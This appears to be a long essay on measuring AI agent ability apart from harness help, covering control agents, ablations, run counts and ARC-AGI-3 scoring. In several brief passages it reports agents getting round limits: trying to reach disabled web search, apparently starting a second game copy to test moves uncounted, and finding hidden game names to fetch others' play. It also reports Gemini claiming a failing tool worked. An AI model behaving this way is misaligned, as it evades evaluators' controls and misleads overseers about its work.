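The evaluator first writes down what the score is supposed to show. If the claim is "This model can find its way around an unfamiliar place," a harness that draws the map could inflate the result. That help wouldn't inflate a result reported as "This model finishes *Pokémon Red* in this harness," because the harness is then part of the product being evaluated.

The same benchmark runs can rank fixed pairs of model and harness reliably but rank the models alone poorly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. They calculated a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked rather than from the particular tasks and harnesses in the test. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model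 and harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can rise only as far as

M / (M + I/h)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, I is the variance that arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and I are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. Most of the benchmarks with published counts had only two or three harnesses, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

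*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple check for a claim about a model. The evaluator lists the decisions that the claim covers and confirms that the model makes all of them. If the harness makes any, the evaluator has to hand those decisions back to the model or make the claim about the whole system instead.

Writing the claim down in advance makes it harder to fit it to the results, but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. The same researchers predicted in writing that steadily worsening faults would hurt agents more than constant faults with the same average. For GPT-5, the benchmark's own scorer showed a small but statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. This effect appeared because the scorer graded the form of the agent's report, and it vanished when the researchers compared the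 submitted data with the correct data.

### Step 2: List the help

Next, the evaluator goes through the rules, the layout, the messages, the harness and anyone who can step in during a run, and notes which part of the claimed work each could do for the agent. PokéAgent's five dimensions are a good checklist for the harness.

Reading the code is better than reading the task description. ComtradeBench, the test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, retry after faults, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original harness retried requests, moved through the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the records, so the model only had to fill in a few blanks, even though the description suggests a test of persistence and care.

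The list identifies what might have helped the agent, but not how much each item helped. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The two harnesses differ in many ways, and listing the differences can't show which of them produced the 9.5-point gap. A long list can also exaggerate the environment's contribution, since agents often ignore available help.

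### Step 3: Run control agents

If a deliberately incapable control agent scores well, the environment must account for some of the score. For example, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. On ComtradeBench, a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5.

The models might have managed most of the work without the harness, so we can't conclude that they contributed 0.7 points. The script's score shows only that a score in the high nineties isn't evidence that they could do most of the work alone.

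ARC Prize ran its control before it released the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software that maps a level as a graph, with game states as nodes and moves as edges. Different series of moves that lead to the same state end at the same node. If the software can map the whole level, it can calculate the chance that random play wins. If the level is too big, it can still bound that chance. Except on introductory levels, random play was allowed to win at most one in 10,000 tries.

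A random agent has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level of ls20, one of the public games. If it can restart and make 1,000 independent tries, its chance of winning at least once is about 94% on that level and about 10% on a level right at the limit. A benchmark that allowed 1,000 free restarts and recorded only completion would therefore credit a random agent with solving the first level of ls20 nearly every time. The official scoring avoids this by counting moves made before a restart.

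Simulating random play is a weaker check than the graph. To be 95% confident that random play wins less than once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator would have to see about 30,000 tries in a row without a win. ARC Prize also ran a million random moves and required that they not beat any level after the introductory one. But if a try lasts 100 moves, a million moves is only 10,000 tries, and a level that random play beats once in 10,000 tries on average would still pass 37% of the time.

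Random play is also a very weak baseline. Suppose a level requires ten correct key presses in a row, with four keys to choose from, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. Random play wins about once in a million tries, so the level easily passes a random-play test. But a program that understands nothing about the game, and only remembers which keys have failed at each point, finds the whole sequence after at most 30 mistakes.

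*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a more capable program of this kind, built for the benchmark's 2025 preview of six games and 52 levels. The program recorded each state it reached, tried the most noticeable objects first, and took the shortest known path to a move it hadn't tried.

| Agent | Levels solved on the three private preview games, with up to 4,000 moves per game |
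|---|---|
| Systematic search, no language model | 10 |
| Random play | 6 |
| Agent built on GPT-4.1 | 5 |

In longer runs, the search solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. Random play did slightly better than the GPT-4.1 agent, which solved five levels. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have credited the agent with some understanding of the games. The preview used the number of moves only to break ties, but the full benchmark penalizes extra moves, which makes this sort of search much less rewarding.

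An evaluator should therefore run several controls, such as an agent that does nothing, one that picks at random from the options the real agent sees, a fixed script and a systematic search. If a control succeeds, the real agent may still have succeeded in a different way. The environment may also help the real agent even when a control fails. For example, random play would almost never finish *Pokémon Red*, but the game's rule on lost battles greatly helps a moderately competent agent.

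### Step 4: Change one feature at a time

To find out how a feature affects a particular agent's results, the evaluator repeats the test without that feature. When the feature is a component, such as a map or a memory, researchers call this an ablation. Suppose two models each play a game under forgiving rules, where a failed attempt does little harm, and again under unforgiving rules, where a failed attempt ends the run.

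| Model | Runs finished under forgiving rules | Runs finished under unforgiving rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| B | 85% | 5% | 80 points |
| A's lead | 5 points | 35 points | |

The models look about equally good under the forgiving rules, but A is far ahead under the unforgiving ones. If the rules affected both models equally, B would have dropped by 50 points, as A did, and finished 35% of its runs. B dropped by 30 points more than that. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the rules depends on the model.

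A difference in reliability could produce this pattern. If a run had 20 equally hard, independent stages, A would have to pass about 95.5% of them to finish 40% of its unforgiving runs, and B about 86% to finish 5%. At those rates, both agents would finish most runs if they could retry. An evaluator can't give a single figure for the effect of the forgiving rules, because they add 50 percentage points to A's completion rate and 80 to B's.

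*MedicalHarness* (2026) expresses the harness's share as a single number. It runs every model in every harness several times and splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. The harness share is the harness part plus the interaction, divided by the total variation. The same calculation works for rules. In the table, leaving out chance, the rules and their interaction with the models account for 92% of the variation and the models for 8%.

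That figure is easy to misread because it depends on which models the evaluator included. Replacing B with a much weaker model C, which finishes 10% of forgiving runs and no unforgiving ones, would lower the rules' share from 92% to 27%, even though the rules and model A stayed the same. Each model's drop in completion rate is more informative than the share.

### When the change brings a new difficulty

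Removing help often changes something else. An evaluator who makes the game unforgiving might also add a warning screen that the models have never seen, or make runs so long that the early part no longer fits in a model's input. B might then fail because of the screen or the length, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the failure to poor reliability.

ComtradeBench (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues) ran seven models on one task with two harnesses and two scorers. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical data, so they tied under either scorer. The second harness left every decision to the model. When those submissions were graded against the correct records, four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

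The models clearly differ in what they can do without the harness. But the second harness also made each model write out all the cleaned records, which has little to do with handling faults. In a version where the harness wrote the file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it handles faults badly. In another task, the list had 750 rows, more than any model could submit at once, and every model failed. The researchers excluded that task.

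Running people under both conditions helps detect this kind of confound. If people finish 95% of runs under forgiving rules and 90% under unforgiving ones, the new version is still clear and manageable, at least for them. If their completion rate drops to 30%, the evaluator has to find out whether ordinary mistakes now end their runs or they misunderstood the new version. ARC Prize had ten people try each candidate game and kept it only if at least two finished. When too few did, the designers looked at where people gave up and watched replays to find confusing mechanics.

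Human runs don't detect difficulties that affect only models. For example, a person could copy and paste 750 rows in seconds. Another option is to let the agents practise with the new version before the test, but practice can lower their scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, seven tutorial mazes lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next maze in all four comparisons, although they helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in three of four.

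### Parts that depend on other parts

Harness components also interact, so the effect of removing one can depend on which others are present. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and a prompt for the agent to review its own work. The questions required several facts, and scores ran from 0 to 1.

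| Model and other components | Score without the review prompt | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools only | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tools only | 0.369 | 0.441 |

An evaluator who tried the review prompt in only one of these settings could conclude that it was harmful, useless or helpful. The smaller model's figures are averages of ten repeats, but Liu ran the larger model only once, so the larger model's gain is less certain. For the smaller model, adding up the components' separate effects accounted for about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, so changing one component at a time was a reasonable first approximation. However, these models are old and fairly weak.

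Testing every combination of k components takes 2^k conditions. An evaluator can use fewer conditions by testing only the full harness, the bare one, the full harness with each component removed in turn, and the bare one with each component added in turn. For five components, that takes 12 conditions instead of 32. A component that affects results in only one of the two harnesses must be interacting with the others.

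*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a harness that rewrites itself. It starts with the screen, the buttons and a text map of the visible area. At intervals during a run, the model rereads its recent play and edits its own instructions, helper agents, saved routines and notes. The paper compares this harness with a minimal one that had the same starting information but no editing. Three Gemini 3 models played *Pokémon Emerald* up to the third gym, with at least three runs per condition.

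| Model | Median milestones reached, minimal harness | Milestones reached, self-editing harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98%, for $215 | 100%, for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, for $30 | 80%, for $42, in the best version |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20%, for $11 | 13% or less |

The editing saved the strongest model money and made the weakest one worse. An average over the three models would hide both effects.

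The paper also attributes most of the advantage over the minimal harness to saved navigation routines. The best routines at first found routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible path, but soon found routes less than 10% longer. This is good evidence that the routines improved, but nobody tested how far the agent would get without them, so their share of the progress is still a guess. The agents never used most of the routines they wrote and seldom looked up their notes, so a list of this harness's components would overstate how much it helped.

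In the closest thing to a removal test, some runs started with a finished harness from an earlier run and could not edit it further. Runs that kept editing navigated as well as these runs or better. The evidence on overall progress is harder to use because the paper contradicts itself about *Pokémon Red*. According to the main text, runs that inherited a harness and kept editing it beat runs that started from scratch at every milestone, but according to the appendix, they fell behind even runs with the minimal harness.

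### Step 5: Test in held-out environments

A held-out environment is one that neither the agent nor the designers of its harness have seen. What the designers have seen matters because a harness can contain what they learned from earlier failures, as in Gemini's second Pokémon run.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers couldn't see at the time. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

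The results on TR87 and BP35 show that a harness's gain on one unseen game is a poor predictor of its gain on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes more broadly that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but TR87 was unseen and the harness carried over to it almost perfectly. The results don't show why the agent failed on BP35. It may have lacked a skill that no harness of this kind could supply. ARC Prize also picked these two games to illustrate an extreme split, so they don't show the average benefit.

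*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026) separates the general parts of a harness from the parts made for one environment. Its general agent used the same code, prompts and tools in every environment. The researcher then changed one instruction, so that the agent was to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of working until it finished. A script replied to these reports with a reminder of the goal and no advice.

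Two further versions were specific to ARC-AGI-3. One added only the scripted restarts after a lost game. The other, a specialised harness, also organised observations by level and required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked. These are the average scores on the 25 public games.

| Model and reasoning setting | General harness | With stop-and-report | With scripted restarts as well | Specialised harness |
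|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Scripted restarts closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report version and the specialised harness. The agent already knew the convention for restarting, so the script gave it no new facts about the games.

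Scripted restarts raised scores but also used more computation, which is a confound. They tripled the cost for GPT-5.5 at the high setting, so the extra computation might explain the gain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised the cost by only 5% to 11% and still added 2 to 7 points, which makes computation a less convincing explanation.

The stop-and-report instruction came out of work on ARC-AGI-3, so the other two benchmarks tested whether it helps elsewhere. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The instruction helped in a second kind of game, but there is little sign that it helps with command-line work.

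Continual Harness has also been adapted from Pokémon to ARC-AGI-3, with three changes to suit the new games. Karten (2026), in an article also called *Continual Harness*, compared it with Hermes, another self-improving harness, using Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games. Continual Harness scored 20.54% and Hermes 8.25%, although Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness 64. On the levels each completed, Continual Harness took about 1.5 times as many actions as people did, and Hermes about 15 times as many.

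Part of that difference may come from the stopping rules. Continual Harness had to stop after using five times as many actions as a human on a level, while Hermes could continue up to 10,000 actions. Hermes could therefore finish levels very inefficiently, which raised both the number of levels it finished and its average number of actions. Each harness also played each game only once.

A held-out environment can be harder or easier than the old one, so a drop in the score doesn't prove that the agent relied on familiar layouts. Control agents and people can again be used to compare the difficulty of the two environments. The new environment stops being held out once designers use its results to improve the harness. Even a secret test loses much of its value if it closely resembles the public one, because a developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train on them.

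### How many runs are enough?

If an agent finishes nine out of ten runs with a map and five out of ten without it, the 40-point gap could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.14, which means that a split at least this uneven would turn up about 14% of the time if the map made no difference. With 18 out of 20 against 10 out of 20, the gap is the same but the p-value is about 0.014, which is much stronger evidence that the map makes a difference.

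Detecting a smaller gap takes far more runs. The figures below are estimates, from a standard approximation, of the runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| A's 5-point lead under forgiving rules | About 680 per model |
| A's 35-point lead under unforgiving rules | About 20 per model |
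| The 30-point interaction | About 45 for each model under each set of rules |

Real tests are often too small. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching among the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench changed one model's score by up to 0.267. With only 15 tasks for each combination, that was a difference of four tasks and wasn't statistically significant. Testing many features, on the other hand, makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator tests 12 features that have no effect, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck.

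Evaluators also have to be careful about replacing runs that crash. An agent that struggles takes longer, so its run is more likely to hit a server failure. Replacing only the crashed runs would therefore remove more bad runs than good ones. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* discarded and restarted the whole batch of tasks when a crash couldn't be repaired.

For games as long as Pokémon, even ten full runs may be impractical. An evaluator can use less compute by saving the game at several milestones and starting many short runs from each. For example, every model could get 20 attempts at Victory Road with the same team and items.

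Starting the agent from a saved game at each milestone loses the effects of its own earlier choices. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed, a mistake that a well-prepared save would have hidden. The saved game also comes without the notes the agent would have written on the way, or with notes that another agent wrote. Success from each milestone doesn't show that the agent could get through all of them in a row. Using saves from several playthroughs, including poorly prepared ones, reduces the problem of missing earlier choices, but it still doesn't test whether the agent can complete the whole sequence.

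### What the logs add

Evaluators can tell from scores whether a change made a difference, and they can often find out how from the logs. In *Pokémon Yellow Legacy*, a modified version of the game, Gemini wrote a tool for choosing a destination in the flying menu. It then called the tool in the wrong format, so the harness ignored the call and pressed "down" instead. Gemini repeated the same call 842 times, and the episode lasted about three and a half hours.

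On a progress chart, the agent looks lost. Karten, Zhang and colleagues found two separate causes in the log, the mismatch with the harness and Gemini's false belief that it could fly to the Power Plant. A clear error message might have fixed the mismatch but not the false belief.

Logs can also reveal help that the evaluator had not listed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports that web search was switched off, but agents tried to search through another route in 15 of 8,424 runs. The study excluded all five batches that contained those runs, whether or not the searches had worked.

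A model's written account of its own play is less reliable than the record of its actions. During the flying episode, Gemini kept writing that its tool was working. Evaluators can also find a plausible explanation in almost any log, especially if they know the result they are trying to explain. It helps to have someone read the logs without knowing which condition they came from, and to treat any explanation as a hypothesis.

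In ComtradeBench, GPT-4o's scores on the duplicates task swung between 0 and 1, which looked like random variation. Logs from 30 further runs showed that it kept asking the data service for page 0, an off-by-one mistake. It solved the task in all 14 runs where it tried a different page number and in none of the other 16. An evaluator could now change only the error message, so that it names the first valid page, and see whether the failures disappear.

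## Which scores and reports make help visible?

An agent that solves a level immediately gets the same completion rate as one that loses twelve times before solving it. Developers can also report how many actions the agent used, how often it passed each milestone, what the run cost and how often people stepped in. These measures show some of the differences that a completion rate leaves out, but they can rank the same agents differently.

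*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares two versions of a coding agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, both using GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting. One version kept a written description of how each game worked. The other also had to write a program that simulated the game, keep it simple, and check it against all the moves recorded so far.

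| Measure | Written description | Checked simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 183 of 183 | 183 of 183 |
| Actions used | 10,111 | 7,758 |
| Cost tokens | 30.6 million | 103.5 million |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | 95.97% | 98.77% |

The two versions tied on completion, but the simulation used 23% fewer actions and more than three times as many cost tokens. Cost tokens are a weighted count of the text the model reads and writes, with more weight on the text it writes. Each version played each game only once, so the small gap in scores could be luck. The gap in cost tokens is less likely to be, because a similar one appeared at a lower reasoning setting.

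### Milestones, costs and interventions

A completion rate doesn't show how far the players who failed got. According to ARC Prize, 4 of 11 people finished the public game lf52 and 4 of 11 finished s5i5, a completion rate of 36% for each. In lf52, another four players completed nine of the ten levels. In s5i5, which has eight levels, only one of the other players reached the last level, and the remaining six completed four or fewer. Some of the people who stopped at the last level of lf52 may have run out of time, since the testers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes.

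A useful milestone report gives the number of runs that reached each milestone, the number that passed it, and the attempts and actions they needed. Four of the eight players who reached the last level of lf52 passed it. That 50% success rate describes only players good enough to get there, so it would probably be lower for everyone who started the game. Pass^k is a better measure of the reliability of whole runs.

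Costs are comparable only if everyone calculates them the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, based on the model's retail price. Rodionov used flat-rate subscriptions instead. In an early test with per-token billing, the bill was about five times the estimate because the service reused much less of the earlier input at the discounted rate.

The choice of which costs to include matters even more for people. ARC Prize calculates that human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting only the electricity that would power their brains reduces this to less than a tenth of a cent.

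Even a rough cost can help readers judge a tiny difference in scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 100.0% for an agent called Tycho, at a cost of $2,986, and 99.9% for one called Retrodict, at $654.

A count of interventions is the least informative of these figures unless it comes with a description of them. Joel Zhang's hint about the Lift Key and his helper for boulder puzzles would each count as one intervention, although the helper did far more of Gemini's work.

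### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3's official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), combines completion with the number of actions. For each level an agent completes, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human count is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. If the ratio of human to agent actions weren't squared, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

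A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21 of the score (4.8%) and the last for 6/21 (28.6%). The first level is deliberately easy, and an agent may pass it by luck. The benchmark's score is the average over all games.

Rodionov's results show how the levels are weighted. In one run with GPT-5.5, the simulation agent completed only the first of six levels in a game called r11l and scored 4.76%, or 1/21. The same agent scored between 47.62% and 100% on that game with weaker models or less reasoning, so a single run can be a poor guide to an agent's ability.

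*ARC-AGI-3* credits the idea to success weighted by path length, a measure from robot navigation that Peter Anderson and colleagues described in 2018. A robot that reaches its goal scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, and a robot that fails scores zero. RHAE replaces the shortest route with the number of actions a person needed on a first attempt, then squares the ratio. An agent can therefore spend some actions exploring before it falls behind the human count, which also includes exploration.

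### The cap on fast levels

An agent that uses fewer actions than the human count can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap that the paper states inconsistently. The text gives the maximum as 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 132%.

The current documentation supports the lower figure. ARC Prize writes that an agent can receive "at most 1.15" for a level, and the release notes from ARC Prize (2026) describe a rise in the "per-level score cap from 100% to 115%". The cap therefore almost certainly applies after squaring.

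Suppose an agent uses far fewer actions than a person on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, then twice as many on the fifth. Its game score is 85% if the cap applies after squaring and 96.5% if it applies before.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels the agent completed. An agent that completes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%. Speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, but not for a level the agent never finished.

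The caps also hide large gains in efficiency. An agent reaches the 115% cap on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the human count. GPT-6 Astra, with the harness that preserves its reasoning, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Most of that reduction does not raise its RHAE score, so developers should also publish the action counts.

Because of the weights and caps, an agent can take fewer actions in total and still get a lower score. Rodionov's simulation agent took 8,347 actions at the lower reasoning setting and 7,758 at the maximum, where it scored 0.2 points lower.

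### When the action limit costs a whole game

The example of an agent taking 100 actions to a human's 10 couldn't occur in official tests, which stop the agent at five times the human count, or 50 actions. *ARC-AGI-3* says this limit has a negligible effect on scores, since such a slow agent would earn very little for the level anyway.

That argument leaves out the later levels, which the agent can't reach once it has to stop. For example, an agent might need six times the human count on the second level of a six-level game but match people on the other five. It would score 91% without the limit and 4.8% with it.

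Agents sometimes recover from a start that slow. In one of Rodionov's runs, an agent took 1,008 actions to complete the first level of sk48, where the human count is 61. It could go on to the second level because Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level. Under the official limit, it would have had to stop at 305 actions and scored zero for the game. The stopping rule alone can therefore make developers' own scores differ from official ones.

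### Trial and error the score doesn't count

RHAE works well for exposing blind trial and error in the game itself, which is why the Hermes harness scored much lower than Continual Harness despite completing more levels.

However, the score ignores reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model, including any plans the agent tries out in its own simulation. Of Rodionov's two versions, the one with the simulation saved 2,353 actions but used an extra 72.9 million cost tokens, or about 31,000 for every action saved. With GPT-5.5, however, the simulation version used 3.26 times as many cost tokens as the written description and scored only 2.3 points more.

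The score measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, so it is still correct when an agent moves work out of the game. An agent that can work out the consequences of a move without making it needs less experience. The score would be inflated if readers took it to show that the agent solved the games with little effort, and a cost figure beside it would correct that misreading.

The uncounted work is a bigger problem if the agent does it in a copy of the real game, because the agent doesn't have to work out the rules first, as it would to write its own simulation. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, an earlier paper by Rodionov, reports that one agent appears to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try out moves without adding to its total. Rodionov then changed the software to reject a second copy.

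Developers can also leave out whole runs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80 and kept the higher score for each.

They disclosed this rule, but the headline figure still includes a second chance that the action count doesn't reflect. Suppose, for example, that an agent is equally likely to score 70 or 100 on any game. With one run per game, it averages 85. If its developers rerun every 70 and keep the better result, the average rises to 92.5 with no improvement in the agent.

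### The luck factor

ARC-AGI-3 originally took its human action count for each level from the second-best player. ARC Prize found a problem with this in at least one level, where players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better. Players who guessed wrong could no longer achieve the lowest possible action count, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize called this the "luck factor".

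Suppose five people complete such a level in 12, 14, 30, 33 and 40 actions, and the two fastest guessed right. An agent that guesses wrong and takes 30 actions would have scored 22% against the second-best player, but it scores 100% against the median player.

The benchmark switched to the median on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If an even number of people completed the level, the benchmark uses the slower of the two middle players. The cap on each level's score rose from 100% to 115% on the same day. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the human count on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

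The median makes the human count less dependent on lucky players, but luck still affects the agent's score because ARC Prize publishes a single run rather than an average of several.

A score of 100% is also higher than an average person would get, because the median covers only the people who completed the level, and many testers didn't complete every level. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

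ARC Prize introduced the squaring and the level weights on 9 March 2026. After that, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person on a level scored 25% for it instead of 50%. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions. A public score from March and one from May may therefore be based on different scoring rules and different games.

### A one-page disclosure

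No single score can show all the help an agent had, but a developer could publish a one-page form that lists most of it. The form below covers Rodionov's earlier experiment, in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 wrote and tested simulations of the public games. The agent scored 58.12% and finished 15 of the 25 games.

| Item | What the paper reports | What it doesn't report |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on failure | After a loss, the agent restarts the current level and keeps the levels it has completed. It has to stop after 1,500 actions on one level. | |
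| Resets allowed and used | The agent may restart a level, which counts as an action, but not the whole game. | How many restarts it used |
| Hints | The prompts contain nothing about particular games. They tell the agent to build, test and simplify its simulation. | |
| Data from hidden state | None. Rodionov also removed the games' real names from everything the agent could read. | |
| Tools | The agent can write and run code. It has templates, programs that check its simulation, and a tool that stops a plan when a prediction fails. It has no web search. | How often it bypassed the planning tool |
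| Changes during the run | All games use the same agent and prompts. Software restarts the agent after a crash, up to ten times per game. | How many of these restarts occurred |
| Human interventions | None mentioned | An explicit statement that there were none |
| Runs discarded | Rodionov threw out all results from an older setup that leaked information. Seven games that broke off early stay in the average with the score they had reached. | How many earlier runs there were |
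| Control agent scores | | Any control agent |
| Versions | Codex 0.128.0 | The versions of the games |

The experiment is well documented. Rodionov also released the full logs, so a reader could work out some of the missing numbers, such as the number of restarts.

The form suggests the score may be too low. Ten games were unfinished, seven of them because of technical failures or usage limits, and the agent might have finished some of them with more time.

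Rodionov developed the agent mostly on ls20, one of the 25 test games, which may have inflated its average score. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 57.02% on ls20, close to its overall average. With the older GPT-5.4, it scored 77.26% on ls20 against an average of 41.29%. With only one run per model, we can't tell whether GPT-5.4's gap came from tuning or luck, but leaving ls20 out of the average would remove this doubt about the average.

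The empty row for control agents is a serious gap, because a reader can't tell what the simulations added. In Rodionov's later study, a simpler agent with the same model and reasoning setting, which only had to keep a written description, scored 58.85%. The simulations may therefore have contributed little to the original result, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because the later one used redesigned software and its runs didn't break off early.

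ARC Prize's official results already include much of the information on the form. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to label the harness, declare any tools, publish replays and explain why it left out any reasoning setting. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, but the published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Readers therefore can't assume that every result followed the written rules.

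### How the form differs from a benchmark checklist

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the two kinds of flaw they found in benchmarks of practical work, as well as what a benchmark's makers report. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, they removed 33 percentage points of overestimated performance.

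The checklist is for examining a benchmark, whereas the disclosure form is for describing a particular run. If two developers use the same benchmark and one of them repairs the harness halfway through or reruns the bad games, the form would record this. It wouldn't reveal that the benchmark's grader accepts wrong answers, which is the kind of fault the checklist is good at finding. For instance, under the checklist, evaluators should be suspicious if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, because those tasks may have shortcuts.

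The checklist recommends an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and ARC Prize's recordings of winning games serve that purpose for ARC-AGI-3. The checklist also recommends freezing the environment on release, but ARC Prize changed 15 public games within weeks of the launch.

The checklist also requires evaluators to isolate agents from the answers, which can reveal leaks that the form would miss. Rodionov tried to hide the games' identities from the start, and would presumably have written "none" under leaked information. Later audits found that agents could still discover a game's real name and search the web for it. In one run, an agent appears to have downloaded a record of someone else's play. Because developers can fill in the form honestly and still be wrong, they should also explain in the entry on hidden data how they checked.

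## Does removing help give a truer score?

A developer who fills in the whole disclosure form still has to choose a headline score. The score with the least help leaves the least room for inflation, but if the test takes away something the agent normally relies on, readers may conclude that the agent lacks an ability it has. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about this in 2026.

### The argument over ARC-AGI-3

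When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it planned to report official scores without a harness. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the official leaderboard is meant to show how close models are to general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A harness written for these games would contain some of its author's understanding of them, so the score would partly measure that understanding. ARC Prize expected a general intelligence to manage without "task-specific external handholding", as its human testers did.

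Even a minimal harness involves choices, such as how to word the prompt. The official test had a very plain harness, since some software still had to show the model each grid and carry out its moves. Its prompt told the model to reply with the exact action it wanted to take, and added that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A model that followed the first instruction literally would reply with only a move, leaving itself no notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a series of posts from mid-2026, includes a reworded prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward.

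The early scores were very low, and ARC Prize looked for the reasons in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, often identified a move's effect without inferring a general rule from it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then kept trying to match the game to a familiar one. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had difficulty forming any theory from its observations.

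By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI was puzzled by its own model's low score, because the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI looked through the logs and found two causes in the harness.

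First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and in ordinary use that reasoning stays in the conversation. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again on every turn.

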